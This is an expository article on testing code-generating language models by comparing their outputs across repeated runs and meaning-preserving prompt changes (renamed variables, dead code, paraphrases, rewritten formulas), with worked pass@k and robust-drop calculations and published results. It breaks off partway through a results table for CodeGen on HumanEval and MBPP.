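# Consistency testing of code generation models and consensus at inference time

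## Why code generators are tested by comparing their own outputs

A code generator is a language model that writes or completes code from a prompt, which can be a description in words, unfinished code, or both. It can return different programs for the same task when a user repeats a prompt, rewords a sentence in it, or renames a variable. Consistency testing makes use of this variation. A tester collects several outputs for one task and compares them with one another, because in ordinary use there is seldom a correct program to compare them with. The same comparison can help choose one of the outputs at inference time, when the model is in use, without retraining it.

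### From prompt to program

A code generator works in tokens, which are short runs of characters such as a word, a bracket or part of a name. Given the prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule uses the scores to choose one token, which is added to the end of the text, and the process repeats until some stopping point. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex models, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) cut off the output wherever a new line began with `def`, `class`, `if`, `print` or a comment sign, because Codex would otherwise have kept writing more functions.

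The same work introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. One of them asks for the sum of the odd numbers that stand at even positions in a list, and worked examples in the prompt make clear that positions count from zero. Here are four programs (made up for illustration) that a generator might return:

```
A  return sum(v for i, v in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0 and v % 2 == 1)
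B  return sum(v for v in lst[::2] if v % 2)
C  return sum(v for i, v in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 1 and v % 2 == 1)
D  return sum(lst[::2])
```

A and B are correct. C counts positions from one, and D forgets that the numbers must be odd.

The step from A to C is a single token, the 0 or 1 after `i % 2 ==`. How often a generator makes that slip depends on the scores and on the temperature $T$, a setting that controls how random the choice is. With $y_i$ as the score of token $i$, the probability of drawing that token is

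$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose the score of "0" is one unit above the score of "1" and no other token matters. The generator draws "0" more than 99% of the time at $T = 0.2$, about 73% at $T = 1$, and about 62% at $T = 2$. Greedy decoding, which users request by setting the temperature to zero, always picks the most probable token, in this case "0".

A low temperature works well for generating one program, but some randomness helps when generating many, because a varied pool is more likely to contain a correct program. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best with a single attempt and 0.8 was best with a hundred. Too much randomness hurts, though, and *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) reports that models struggled to solve HumanEval problems at all at a temperature of 1.5.

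### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Greedy decoding is guaranteed to give the same output for a prompt only if the arithmetic repeats exactly, and on graphics processors it often does not. Computers round, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digits, and the order of addition changes with the hardware and the number of requests in the server's batch. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another run on the same question, and the two answers diverged from that point.

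The effect on scores is uneven. Yuan and colleagues ran models under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one small reasoning model using 16-bit numbers (the BF16 format), the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve combinations was 1.67 percentage points on an easy set of programming problems and 9.15 points on a competition mathematics set. With 32-bit numbers, these fell to 0.37 and zero.

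Someone who calls a hosted model cannot control any of this. According to an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), nearly all such services are nondeterministic mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, varies. Engineers can remove the variation, but doing so slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own serving software.

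When sampling is on, a model's answers to the same prompt can vary widely. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT each of 829 programming tasks five times with identical wording. At the default temperature of 1, for 47.56% of the HumanEval tasks, no test produced the same output from all five programs. For 39.63% of the HumanEval tasks, one program passed every test and another passed none. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these rates provide little evidence about current systems, though the mechanisms that caused the variation still exist.

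### Scoring with tests: pass@1 and pass@k

Where a trusted test suite exists, evaluators can score a generator directly. The usual measure is pass@1, the probability that a single generated program passes all tests of a task, averaged over tasks. On the odd-numbers problem above, the 12-billion-parameter Codex model had a chance of 0.17. The wider measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ programs passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate $n \geq k$ programs per task, count the $c$ that pass, and compute

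$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible draws of $k$ programs that contain only failures. If two of five programs pass, pass@1 is 2/5, or 0.4. For $k = 2$ there are ten possible pairs, three of which contain only failures, so pass@2 is 0.7. The shortcut $1-(1-0.4)^2$ gives 0.64, which is too low. The gap shrinks in larger pools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches the formula with an example of 50 passes among 200 programs, for which the estimator gives 0.948 at $k = 10$ and the shortcut gives 0.944.

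Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval tasks when it generated one program per task and 70.2% when it generated a hundred. To get the higher rate, a user must already have the tests and use them to find the program that works, and someone using autocomplete in an editor doesn't have them.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any means of determining whether an output is correct, such as a reference program, a trusted test suite or a person who knows the answer. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck for the whole field, because tools can produce any number of test inputs but someone then has to check the results by hand. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM*, attribute the problem either to having no method of computing the correct output or to having one that takes too many resources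 to apply.

The problem tends to be acute for generated code, since people mostly request programs they do not yet have. Any tests that exist cover only part of the behaviour. HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per problem, and a small suite lets wrong programs pass. Program D above returns the right answer for [5, 8, 7, 1], where both numbers at even positions are odd, and for a list of five threes. The error shows only on a list such as [30, 13, 24, 321], where the numbers at even positions are even and D returns 54 instead of 0.

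### Metamorphic testing

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test programs without an oracle. The tester derives new inputs from a test that had apparently succeeded and checks whether the results are consistent. For example, it is hard to check whether a program has found the shortest path between two points on a large map, but if all roads run both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x.

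The standard example, also used in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016), is a program that computes the sine function and returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could tell whether that is right, but they can run the program again on π − 12 and compare the results, because sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. If the two results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. A rule like this, which must hold between the outputs for related inputs, is called a metamorphic relation.

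A violation of the relation proves that a program has a fault, but a program can pass the check and still be wrong. For example, a sine program that returned 1 for every input would satisfy sin(x) = sin(π − x). Checking a second relation, sin(−x) = −sin(x), would catch that fault, but a program that always returned 0 would satisfy both relations.

For code generators the relation is that prompts which ask for the same program should yield programs that behave the same. A tester starts from an original prompt and applies a task-preserving transformation, a change meant to leave the requested behaviour alone, such as a new variable name. The result is a variant. Write $G(p)$ for the program, or candidate, that the generator returns for prompt $p$. If $p'$ is a variant of $p$, then

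$$G(p)(x) = G(p')(x) \quad \text{for every valid input } x$$

This is harder to apply than the sine rule because the outputs are themselves programs, so someone has to decide what counts as "the same", and because the generator is partly random. Barr and colleagues warn that checking whether outputs are equal is usually not enough when the system under test varies from run to run, and some testers instead compare outputs statistically over many runs.

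### Text and behaviour

Textual agreement is a poor guide to behavioural agreement, which means giving the same results on the same inputs. Programs A and C differ by one character but return 12 and 1 for the list [5, 8, 7, 1], while programs A and B look quite different but return the same sum for every list of integers. When Chen and colleagues at OpenAI scored Codex outputs with BLEU, a measure from machine translation of word overlap with a reference text, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

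Comparing text takes little compute and works even on fragments that cannot run, because nothing has to be executed. Comparing behaviour requires runnable programs, a safe place to execute them, and test inputs. Even then, two programs that agree on the chosen inputs may differ on others, as A and D do.

### Three sources of variation

Two candidates can differ because of repeated sampling of one prompt, a change in the prompt, or the use of different models. Experiments that mix these sources are hard to interpret. Suppose that candidates for a prompt and for its reworded variant disagree in 25% of pairs, but candidates sampled twice from the original prompt also disagree in 20% of pairs. Most of the 25% is then due to chance rather than sensitivity to wording. A fair test of a transformation therefore needs a baseline from repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, and greedy decoding does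 not fully remove that need, for the reasons above.

Using different models resembles N-version programming, an old idea in fault-tolerant computing. Engineers implement the same software in several ways, run the versions in parallel and settle differences by vote. The vote helps to the extent that the versions fail independently. Samples from one model share the same training, so there is less reason to expect them to fail independently. Separate models may fail more independently, though they can also share errors.

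### What comparison can see

Pools of candidates fall into four cases, which the programs above can illustrate.

| Pool | Result of comparison | What an oracle would add |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Agree | Both right |
| C and another program that counts from one | Agree | Both wrong |
| A and C | Disagree | One is right |
| C and D | Disagree | Neither is right |

Comparing programs' outputs shows only whether they agree. It does not show whether a consensus is correct or, when candidates disagree, whether any of them is worth keeping. But if two programs give different results for the same input and the task allows only one right result, at least one of the programs is wrong.

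*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) defines a generator's incoherence on a task as the probability that two independently generated programs differ on a randomly drawn input. When two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, so incoherence is at most twice the probability that a single program errs on such an input. A generator whose programs disagree 30% of the time must be wrong at least 15% of the time.

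They then tested 16 models on two standard benchmarks, usually with ten programs per task. The programs disagreed on 69% of the tasks with errors on one benchmark and 66% on the other, with no false alarms. Using fifty programs per task instead of ten raised detection by eight percentage points. This is a strong result for a method that uses no reference program, but it misses about a third of the tasks with errors. Tasks with no disagreement had a much lower error rate than average, so agreement is some evidence of correctness, though how strong it is depends on how often the programs make the same mistake.

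### Two uses of consistency

One use of comparing outputs is to find faults. If a generator's outputs for a prompt and its variants disagree, the generator is unreliable on that task, and the tester can report this without knowing which output is wrong.

Comparing outputs can also help choose one. A version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one program per problem. When Chen and colleagues at OpenAI generated a hundred programs per problem and kept the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, the figure rose to 44.5%. An oracle that picked a correct program whenever the hundred included one reached 77.5%. On about a third of the problems, the model had written a correct program but the selection rule did not choose it. Consensus selection tries to recover some of these by returning the candidate that agrees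 most with the others under a stated rule. It needs no access to the model's weights. *CCTEST* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the same set of altered prompts both to expose faults and to choose a completion. Consensus selection cannot produce a correct program if none of the candidates is correct.

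## Changing the prompt without changing the task

When two programs disagree, a tester can conclude that at least one is wrong only if both prompts describe the same task. If a transformation accidentally changes the task, both programs may be correct, and the tester blames the generator for a flaw in the test. The main difficulty in making variants is therefore keeping the requested behaviour fixed, and how hard this is depends on whether the tester rewrites code, text or a formula.

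### Rewriting code

The code in a prompt is often an unfinished function that the generator has to complete. Li and colleagues took 2,910 complete Python functions, used the first half of each as a prompt, and built nine transformations into their tool CCTEST. The examples below are theirs, except for the two lines of dead code (code that never runs), which follow their description.

| Transformation | Before | After |
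|---|---|---|
| Rename a parameter, fixed style | `def add(a, b):` | `def add(a, Param1):` |
| Rename a parameter, context style | `def add(a, b):` | `def add(a, Add_Param_b):` |
| Rename a local variable, fixed style | `res = a > b` | `LocalVar1 = a > b` |
| Rename a local variable, context style | `res = a > b` | `compare_res = a > b` |
| Replace an operator | `a += b` | `a = a + b` |
| Rewrite a boolean condition | `if ignore:` | `if ignore == (b == b):` |
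| Insert dead code, fixed style | (nothing) | `if False: TempVar = 0` |
| Insert dead code, context style | (nothing) | `if a != a: add_TempVar = 0` |
| Insert a print statement | (nothing) | `print(b)` |

The fixed style uses the same stock names everywhere. The context style builds each new name from the function's name (`compare` in the fourth row) and the old name. Many functions contain no `+=` and no simple `if`, so the 2,910 functions gave 19,898 variants instead of 26,190 (nine per function).

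Later collections are larger. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) contains more than 30 transformations of code, text and layout. Some swap the two sides of a comparison, so that `a < b` becomes `b > a`, or turn `for` loops into `while` loops. Others rename the most frequent variable to `VAR_0`, to a random string such as `z5`, or to a name that CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, predicts from the surrounding lines. The layout changes add blank lines, replace spaces with tabs, split a long line, or turn a docstring (the quoted description at the top of a Python function) into ordinary comments. Layout changes are the easiest to defend, because Python runs the program the same way as long as the indentation stays consistent.

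In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) studied translating C programs into Rust, so their prompts contained whole programs. They collected 51 rewrites, 21 of them new, and sorted them into six levels, from comments and indentation up to decision logic. One rewrite at the top level applies De Morgan's law, which turns `!(a && b)` into `!a || !b`. Every rewrite had to be syntactically correct, equivalent to the original and realistic. Most made little difference to GPT-4o mini, the model they tested.

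### Rewriting text

Two people who want the same function will rarely describe it in the same words, which is the main argument for varying the text of a prompt. For docstrings, Wang and colleagues chose ten transformations from an existing library for natural language. One of their task descriptions contains the words "find all words which are at least 4 characters long in a string". Four of its variants read as follows:

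| Transformation | Variant |
|---|---|
| Translate into German and back | find all words in a string at least 4 characters long |
| Add typing errors | find all words which are ar leasy 4 characters long in a string |
| Change the tense | find all words which was at least 4 characters long in a string |
| Substitute synonyms | find all words which equal at least 4 character long in a chain |

The first is a good paraphrase. The last is barely English, and it replaces "string" with "chain", which means something else. The worked examples in the prompt stay the same, so they still show what the function should return even when the sentence above them no longer makes sense.

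Some words in a prompt are also names in the program. If the tester replaced "list" with a synonym, the sentence might no longer refer to Python's list type. Wang and colleagues therefore parse the prompt together with its reference solution, extract the names of functions, variables and types, and leave them out of the text changes. They transform function names separately, for example from `find_char_long` to `findCharLong` or `discover_char_long`, and update every mention of the name in the prompt.

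A language model can write more fluent paraphrases. In *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent*, Akhond and Uddin (2025) prompt a model to transform a task description under a named relation, such as paraphrase, logical inversion, breaking the task into steps, or translation into another language. A second model scores how similar the variant is to the original. If the score is below 0.8, the system discards the variant or tries again, up to three times.

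Li and colleagues tried changing comments but gave up on the idea. Comments in code are short and plain, and most contain no adjectives, so the methods for testing translation software could change little in them.

### Rewriting formulas

Some prompts contain a formula that the program must evaluate or solve. Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation*, keep the English text of such prompts fixed and change only the formula. They start from a grammar, a set of rules that defines which formulas are allowed. A formula $F$ is either a single expression $E$ or an equation between two expressions. The simplest expressions are numbers, coefficients (the letters a to e) and variables (x, y or z). Larger expressions combine two expressions by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or a power,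 or apply a function such as a sine or a logarithm to one. The grammar also allows brackets and derivatives. For example, multiplying $a$ and $x$ gives the expression $a \times x$, and adding $b$ gives $a \times x + b$.

On top of the grammar are 18 types of mutation for equations and 12 for expressions. For equations, typical rules apply the same operation to both sides:

$$E_1 = E_2 \;\Rightarrow\; E_1 + I = E_2 + I \qquad\qquad E_1 = E_2 \;\Rightarrow\; E_1 \times I = E_2 \times I$$

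An expression has only one side, so its rules do something and undo it at once:

$$E \;\Rightarrow\; E + I - I \qquad\qquad E \;\Rightarrow\; E \times I / I$$

Here $I$ is a non-zero number or a coefficient. Other rules reorder a sum, add zero, multiply by one or rename a variable.

Even simple changes of this kind can cause a model to generate incorrect code. In one task, the program must find all numbers with b digits that are also the b-th power of a natural number. GPT-4o correctly computed $x$ as the power when the prompt gave the formula $x = a^b$, but when the prompt gave the equivalent $x + b = a^b + b$, it incorrectly set $x$ to $a^b + b$.

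Sarker and colleagues measure how far a variant is from the original by its syntactic distance, the number of mutations needed to produce it. Applying $n$ mutations in sequence to a formula $F$ gives a variant $F' = M^n(F)$ at distance $n$. For example, adding $b$ to both sides of $x = a^b$ and then doubling both sides gives $(x + b) \times 2 = (a^b + b) \times 2$, which is at distance 2. Subtracting $b$ in the second step instead would have restored the original formula. To avoid counting such repeats, their stricter procedures generate all the distinct formulas at distance 1, then those at distance 2 that have not already appeared, and so on. With up to 20 variants per prompt at each distance from 1 to 5, their 52 prompts gave about 4,000 variants.

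### Checking the form of a variant

The simplest check is whether the new code parses, meaning it follows the language's grammar. Li and colleagues ran all 19,898 variants through Python's own parser, and every one passed.

Parsing also produces a syntax tree, in which each statement, operator and name is a node. If the original tree has $n$ nodes and a comparison tool can match $m$ of them to nodes in the variant's tree, the distance between the two is

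$$d = 1 - \frac{m}{n}$$

Renaming a variable leaves this distance at zero. Of all the variants, 90.16% were within 0.05 of the original and 98.46% were within 0.1. The few larger distances came mostly from short prompts, where a small change affects a large share of the tree. Three unmatched nodes give a distance of 0.03 in a tree of 100 nodes but 0.15 in a tree of 20.

Both checks test only form. The mistake that separated programs A and C in the odd-numbers example, changing `i % 2 == 0` to `i % 2 == 1`, produces code that still parses and has a tree of the same shape.

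Code that parses may not even run. To illustrate dead code, Wang and colleagues show a function that removes letters from a string, with these lines inserted ahead of its loop:

```
if False:
    break
for i in range(len(s)):
```

Python's parser accepts a `break` outside a loop, but current versions of Python will not compile one, even in a branch that can never run. The finished function will fail whatever the generator writes next, and a tester who only parsed the variant would record that as the generator's error. Compiling the variant catches the problem and takes almost no computation.

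### When an equivalent rewrite is not equivalent

Python decides what an operator does when the program runs, depending on the values it meets. A rewrite that is safe for numbers can therefore change the behaviour for other types, and some of the transformations in CCTEST do. Replacing `a += b` with `a = a + b` is one of them:

```
def total(a, b):
    a += b            # variant: a = a + b
    return a

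x = [1]
total(x, [2])         # both versions return [1, 2]
print(x)              # original: [1, 2]    variant: [1]
```

If the caller passes in a list `a`, `a += b` changes the caller's list, while `a = a + b` builds a new list and leaves the caller's unchanged. A test that checks only return values will miss this difference. If `b` is a tuple, which is an immutable sequence, `a += b` also appends its elements to the list, but `a = a + b` raises an error.

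The boolean rewrite turns `if ignore:` into `if ignore == (b == b):`. Since `b == b` is normally true, this amounts to `if ignore == True:`. The two conditions agree when `ignore` is True, False, 0, 1 or None. They differ when it is any other non-zero number, such as 5, or a non-empty string or list, because Python treats these values as true in a condition but they don't equal `True`. If `b` is NaN, the value for an undefined number, `b == b` is false, so the rewritten condition gives the opposite result when `ignore` is True or False. Writing `if ignore and True:` would have avoided both problems.

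A print statement leaves a function's return value alone but adds a line to the program's output. The extra line doesn't affect tests that call a function and check what it returns, but it breaks the comparison when Sarker and colleagues compare the answers printed by compiled C programs.

Renaming parameters is safer, but it can break calls that name their arguments. In Python, `add(a=1, b=2)` fails once `b` has been renamed to `Param1`. Switching between `for` and `while` loops can also change what a program does. A `for` loop over `range(len(s))` fixes the number of passes at the start, whereas `while i < len(s)` rechecks the length of `s` before every pass, so the results can differ if the loop shortens `s`.

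These exceptions matter less to Li and colleagues than to most testers, because their tool compares the text of completions and they ask only that a variant keep a similar structure. For a tester who runs the programs, the exceptions would cause false alarms. To prevent these, the tester can apply the same rewrite to the complete function and run it alongside the original before using either as a prompt. The inputs should include lists and unusual values, and the comparison should cover printed output and changes to the arguments as well as the return value. To catch a renamed parameter, some calls must also pass arguments by name. Even then, matching results do not prove that the two functions are equivalent.

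### Why paraphrase is harder to certify

Two formulas are equivalent if they always have the same value when the same numbers replace their letters. This definition lets someone prove a mutation rule correct once and then use it without further checking. It also means that if each rule in a chain preserves the meaning, the whole chain does too. Sarker and colleagues say they work with formulas for this reason, since changing English text can alter its meaning through ambiguity.

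The proof holds only when its conditions are met. Their rules exclude the number zero but allow multiplication and division by a coefficient, which is often an input to the program and may be zero at run time. If $a = 0$, the equation $a \times x = a \times 2$ is true for every $x$, but $x = 2$ is not. One of their prompts avoids this by stating that none of the inputs is zero, and a tester who uses the rules elsewhere needs a similar guarantee. Computer arithmetic also rounds, so for 31 prompts they accept results within a small tolerance of the reference.

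No such definition exists for English sentences, so someone has to judge each paraphrase separately. Wang and colleagues showed 150 pairs of original and changed prompts to five annotators who knew Python. The annotators scored each pair 1 if the meaning was exactly preserved, 0.5 if it had changed slightly and 0 if it had changed completely. The average score was 0.92, and for 90% of the pairs at least three of the five gave a 1. This is a good result for automatic rewriting, but it leaves one pair in ten in doubt. If a tenth of the variants described a different task, a perfect generator could appear to fail on those variants. The 90% figure also covers all the transformations together, including layout changes, which cannot alter the task and so probably raise the figure.

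Automatic scoring takes less work but is less reliable. A similarity model turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. Wang and colleagues reported an average similarity of 0.93 between docstrings and their variants, where 1 means identical. Yet the name `intErpErse` scored only 0.21 against `interperse`, although they differ only in capitalization. High scores for prompts that describe different tasks are a more worrying error. "At least 4 characters" and "at most 4 characters" share nearly all their words and could easily pass a threshold of 0.8, but they ask for different programs.

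A paraphrase can also make the task clearer. In one description used by Akhond and Uddin, the required output is "a set of strings", where "set" could mean the data type or just a group of things. The model's code returned a list and failed the tests. After a paraphrase that Akhond and Uddin considered more explicit about the return type, the code returned a Python set and passed. Such a paraphrase is useful for getting better code, but it makes a consistency test ambiguous, because the disagreement may be due to the original wording as much as to the model.

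### Which transformations expose the most

Li and colleagues took their functions from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises, and CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source code. For each transformation, they report its share of all the outliers they found. An outlier is a completion whose text is unusually far from the completions for the other variants of the same program. Transformations that apply to many programs tend to have larger shares because they produce more variants, so the table shows each transformation's share of the outliers divided by its share of the variants. A ratio of 1 means that the transformation produced as many outliers as its number of variants would predict.

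| Transformation | LeetCode variants | Outlier share | Ratio | CodeSearchNet variants | Outlier share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter, fixed | 601 | 11.35% | 0.81 | 2,207 | 11.62% | 0.82 |
| Parameter, context | 600 | 8.38% | 0.60 | 2,207 | 14.59% | 1.03 |
| Local variable, fixed | 505 | 17.03% | 1.45 | 1,914 | 14.32% | 1.17 |
| Local variable, context | 506 | 11.89% | 1.01 | 1,918 | 12.43% | 1.01 |
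| Operator | 253 | 3.51% | 0.60 | 153 | 0.27% | 0.28 |
| Boolean condition | 38 | 0.54% | 0.61 | 314 | 1.62% | 0.80 |
| Dead code, fixed | 598 | 17.03% | 1.22 | 2,297 | 15.41% | 1.05 |
| Dead code, context | 594 | 17.57% | 1.27 | 2,297 | 18.11% | 1.23 |
| Print statement | 601 | 12.70% | 0.91 | 2,295 | 11.62% | 0.79 |

On the LeetCode functions, context-style dead code has about 33 times the outlier share of the boolean rewrite, but only twice as many outliers per variant. Li and colleagues attribute the low shares of the boolean and operator rewrites to how few programs they apply to, and this explains most of the difference for the boolean rewrite. On CodeSearchNet, the boolean rewrite produces about as many outliers per variant as print statements and fixed-style parameter names do. The operator rewrite produces few outliers per variant on both datasets, perhaps because `a = a + b` is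 such ordinary code.

The ratios for these two rewrites are based on very little data. All the published shares match whole multiples of 1/370 to two decimals, which suggests that Li and colleagues calculated them from 370 outliers per dataset. If so, the boolean rewrite's share on LeetCode represents two outliers, and the operator rewrite's share on CodeSearchNet represents one.

Dead code and fixed-style names for local variables have ratios above 1 on both datasets, so a tester with a limited budget might start with them. But dead code also changes the structure of the prompt more than the other transformations do, and a completion that looks different may still be correct. A high ratio shows that a transformation changes the output, but not whether the new output is wrong.

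The available figures for text and formulas measure correctness, not outliers, so they can't be compared directly with the ratios above. Wang and colleagues report results for each of their transformations separately, and Sarker and colleagues score each mutation by how much it lowers the share of correct programs. The choice between code, text and formulas therefore depends on what the tester needs. Paraphrases resemble the variation that users produce, but each one needs checking. Formula rules can generate thousands of variants without human review if their conditions hold, but they only work on prompts that contain a formula.

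### Whether unnatural names make a fair test

Few programmers would name a variable `LocalVar1`. A generator learns from code that people wrote, so one could object that such names test it on input it will rarely receive, and that its failures on that input mean little.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the names they use are rare, but say they kept the changes small on purpose. Larger changes might break the structural similarity their comparison depends on, and they say the small ones were enough to expose many faults. The context style makes the names somewhat more realistic, though they say realism was not their highest priority. They leave using a language model to produce more natural variants for later work, citing cost as the main concern.

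Their data only partly support the objection. If odd names were the main cause of the outliers, the fixed style should do more damage than the context style in every case. It does for local variables, with ratios of 1.45 against 1.01 on LeetCode and 1.17 against 1.01 on CodeSearchNet. For parameters on CodeSearchNet, the order reverses, with a ratio of 0.82 for fixed names such as `Param1` and 1.03 for context names.

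In one of their examples, GitHub's Copilot stopped solving the problem after they renamed a local variable in the fixed style. It instead wrote a run of lines that set `localvar4`, `localvar5` and other numbered variables to zero, apparently because it treated the number in the new name as part of a series. A programmer who numbers variables could meet the same failure, but the example is weak evidence of how Copilot handles ordinary names. In another example, the renaming helped. GPT-J, an older open model, completed the original prompt poorly but did much better after they gave a parameter a stock name.

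Natural names can also be misleading. In Wang and colleagues' example, CodeBERT renamed a string from `s` to `lines`, which looks more like real code than `LocalVar1` but wrongly suggests several lines of text. Naturalness is also hard to measure. The annotators agreed less about it than about whether the meaning had changed. On average, they rated the naturalness of unchanged prompts at 0.92 out of 1 and that of variants at 0.75 or 0.80, depending on the benchmark. Typing errors and random capitals caused most of the drop.

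The objection holds when a tester wants to estimate how often users will run into trouble, because that requires variants users would write. Weiss and colleagues made realism a requirement for this reason. A tester looking for faults can still use `LocalVar1`, because it is a legal name and doesn't change the task. If the two resulting programs behave differently where only one result is allowed, at least one of them is wrong.

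## How much the output changes when the prompt does

The tester then measures how much the generator's programs change across the prompt variants. Most published measures count correct programs, so they need a test suite or a reference program. They combine the results for several variants in different ways, so the same results can show no loss under one measure and a loss of half under another.

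### Four measures on one set of results

Suppose a tester runs an original prompt and three variants of it five times each, and tests every program (the results are made up).

| Prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | 0.8 |
| Variant 1 | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | 0.8 |
| Variant 2 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | 0.8 |
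| Variant 3 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0.8 |

Wang and colleagues measure the worst case. For each prompt $x$ they create $s$ variants with the same transformation and generate $n$ programs per variant. A run counts as a success only if the programs for all $s$ variants are correct in that run. Robust pass@k is the pass@k formula with the number of successful runs, $r$, in place of the number of correct programs. For $k = 1$ it reduces to

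$$\text{RP}_s\text{@}1 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\frac{r}{n}\right]$$

In the table, all three variants pass only in runs 3 and 5, so $r = 2$ and robust pass@1 is 0.4. Their second measure, robust drop, expresses the loss relative to the score on the original prompts:

$$\text{RD}_s\text{@}k = \frac{\text{pass@}k - \text{RP}_s\text{@}k}{\text{pass@}k}$$

Here that gives (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8, or 50%.

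A generator can also fail on the original prompt and succeed on a variant, which is a kind of instability too. For this, Wang and colleagues define robust relative, which counts changes in both directions. With one program per prompt and $N$ tasks,

$$\text{RR}_s\text{@}1 = \frac{RC^{-} + RC^{+}}{N}$$

where $RC^-$ is the number of tasks on which the original passes and at least one variant fails, and $RC^+$ is the number on which the original fails and at least one variant passes. If the five runs in the table were five tasks, runs 1, 2 and 4 would be losses and run 3 a gain, so the result would be 80%.

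Sarker and colleagues use an average instead. Their syntactic robustness degree is the share of variants for which the generated program matches a reference program:

$$\frac{|\mathcal{F}^{eq}|}{|\mathcal{F}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of variants of a formula and $\mathcal{F}^{eq}$ is the subset with a matching program. The degree is 2/3 in run 1 and 1 in run 3, and it averages 0.8 over the five runs.

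Each variant in the table did exactly as well as the original prompt, and the average reflects this. The robust drop of 50% comes entirely from the failures falling in different runs, even though run 1 of one variant has no special connection with run 1 of another. If all three failures had fallen in the same run, robust pass@1 would have been 0.8 and the drop zero.

### A generator that always prints zero

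Sarker and colleagues first defined a generator as syntactically robust if two prompts with the same text and equivalent formulas always yield equivalent programs. This definition needs no reference program, but they noticed a loophole in it, since a generator that answered every prompt with the same C program, which prints 0 and stops, would satisfy it.

To close the loophole, they write a correct reference program for each prompt and count a variant only if the generated program matches it. The trivial generator then scores zero on any task whose answer is not always 0. They run both programs on 100 random inputs to check for a match, and count code that does not compile as a mismatch. They reviewed 100 generated programs by hand and found no wrong program that had passed.

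This repair requires an oracle, which removes the main advantage of consistency testing. It also fails to separate instability from inability, because a generator that makes the same mistake for the original prompt and every variant scores zero even though its behaviour never changes. A robustness degree therefore means little without the score for the original prompt.

### Separating the change from chance

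Repeated runs of the unchanged prompts provide a baseline for how much the scores vary by chance alone. Suppose a generator attempts 100 tasks five times with the original prompts and solves 78, 82, 80, 77 and 83 of them. The mean is 80 and the standard deviation is about 2.5. The tester then runs one set of prompt variants once, and the generator solves 76 tasks.

A loss of four tasks looks like an effect, but with a spread this wide, estimated from only five runs, a further run of the unchanged prompts could easily score anywhere from 72 to 88 (a 95% range). If the tester runs the variants five times as well, and they average 76 with the same spread, the standard error of the difference is

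$$2.55 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.6$$

The difference now has to exceed about 3.7 tasks to be significant at the 5% level, so a difference of four tasks is just significant. A tester who tries 51 transformations at that level should still expect two or three significant differences by chance.

Worst-case scores need a stricter control, because they fall as the number of variants grows even if the variants have no effect. If a generator always solves 60 of 100 tasks, never solves 20, and solves the other 20 half the time, one run solves 70 on average. On average, it solves 65 in both of two runs but only 60.6 in all of five, because an uncertain task has a one in 32 chance of passing five times in a row. Sending the identical prompt five times and treating the copies as variants would therefore produce a robust drop of 13%. Running the identical prompt as many times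 as there are variants gives a baseline, and only the drop beyond that baseline can be attributed to the transformation.

Under greedy decoding, repeated runs of one prompt mostly agree, so they don't show how much the output can vary after a trivial edit. When two tokens are nearly tied, almost any edit can change which one the model picks, and each additional prompt variant is another chance for this to happen. A better baseline is a set of trivial edits, such as added blank lines, equal in number to the variants being tested.

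### The first large measurements

Wang and colleagues tested nine models from three families, CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J, which had between one and 16 billion parameters. They used greedy decoding and five variants per transformation, on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. They then pooled the transformations in each category. A task counted as solved under changes to the docstring only if the model succeeded on all five variants from each of ten transformations. These are the results for the strongest model, the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen trained further on Python:

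| Change | HumanEval, original | Worst case | Drop | MBPP, original | Worst case | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5% | 12.8% | 58% | 40.7% | 16.3% | 60% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 30% | 40.7% | 27.9% | 31% |
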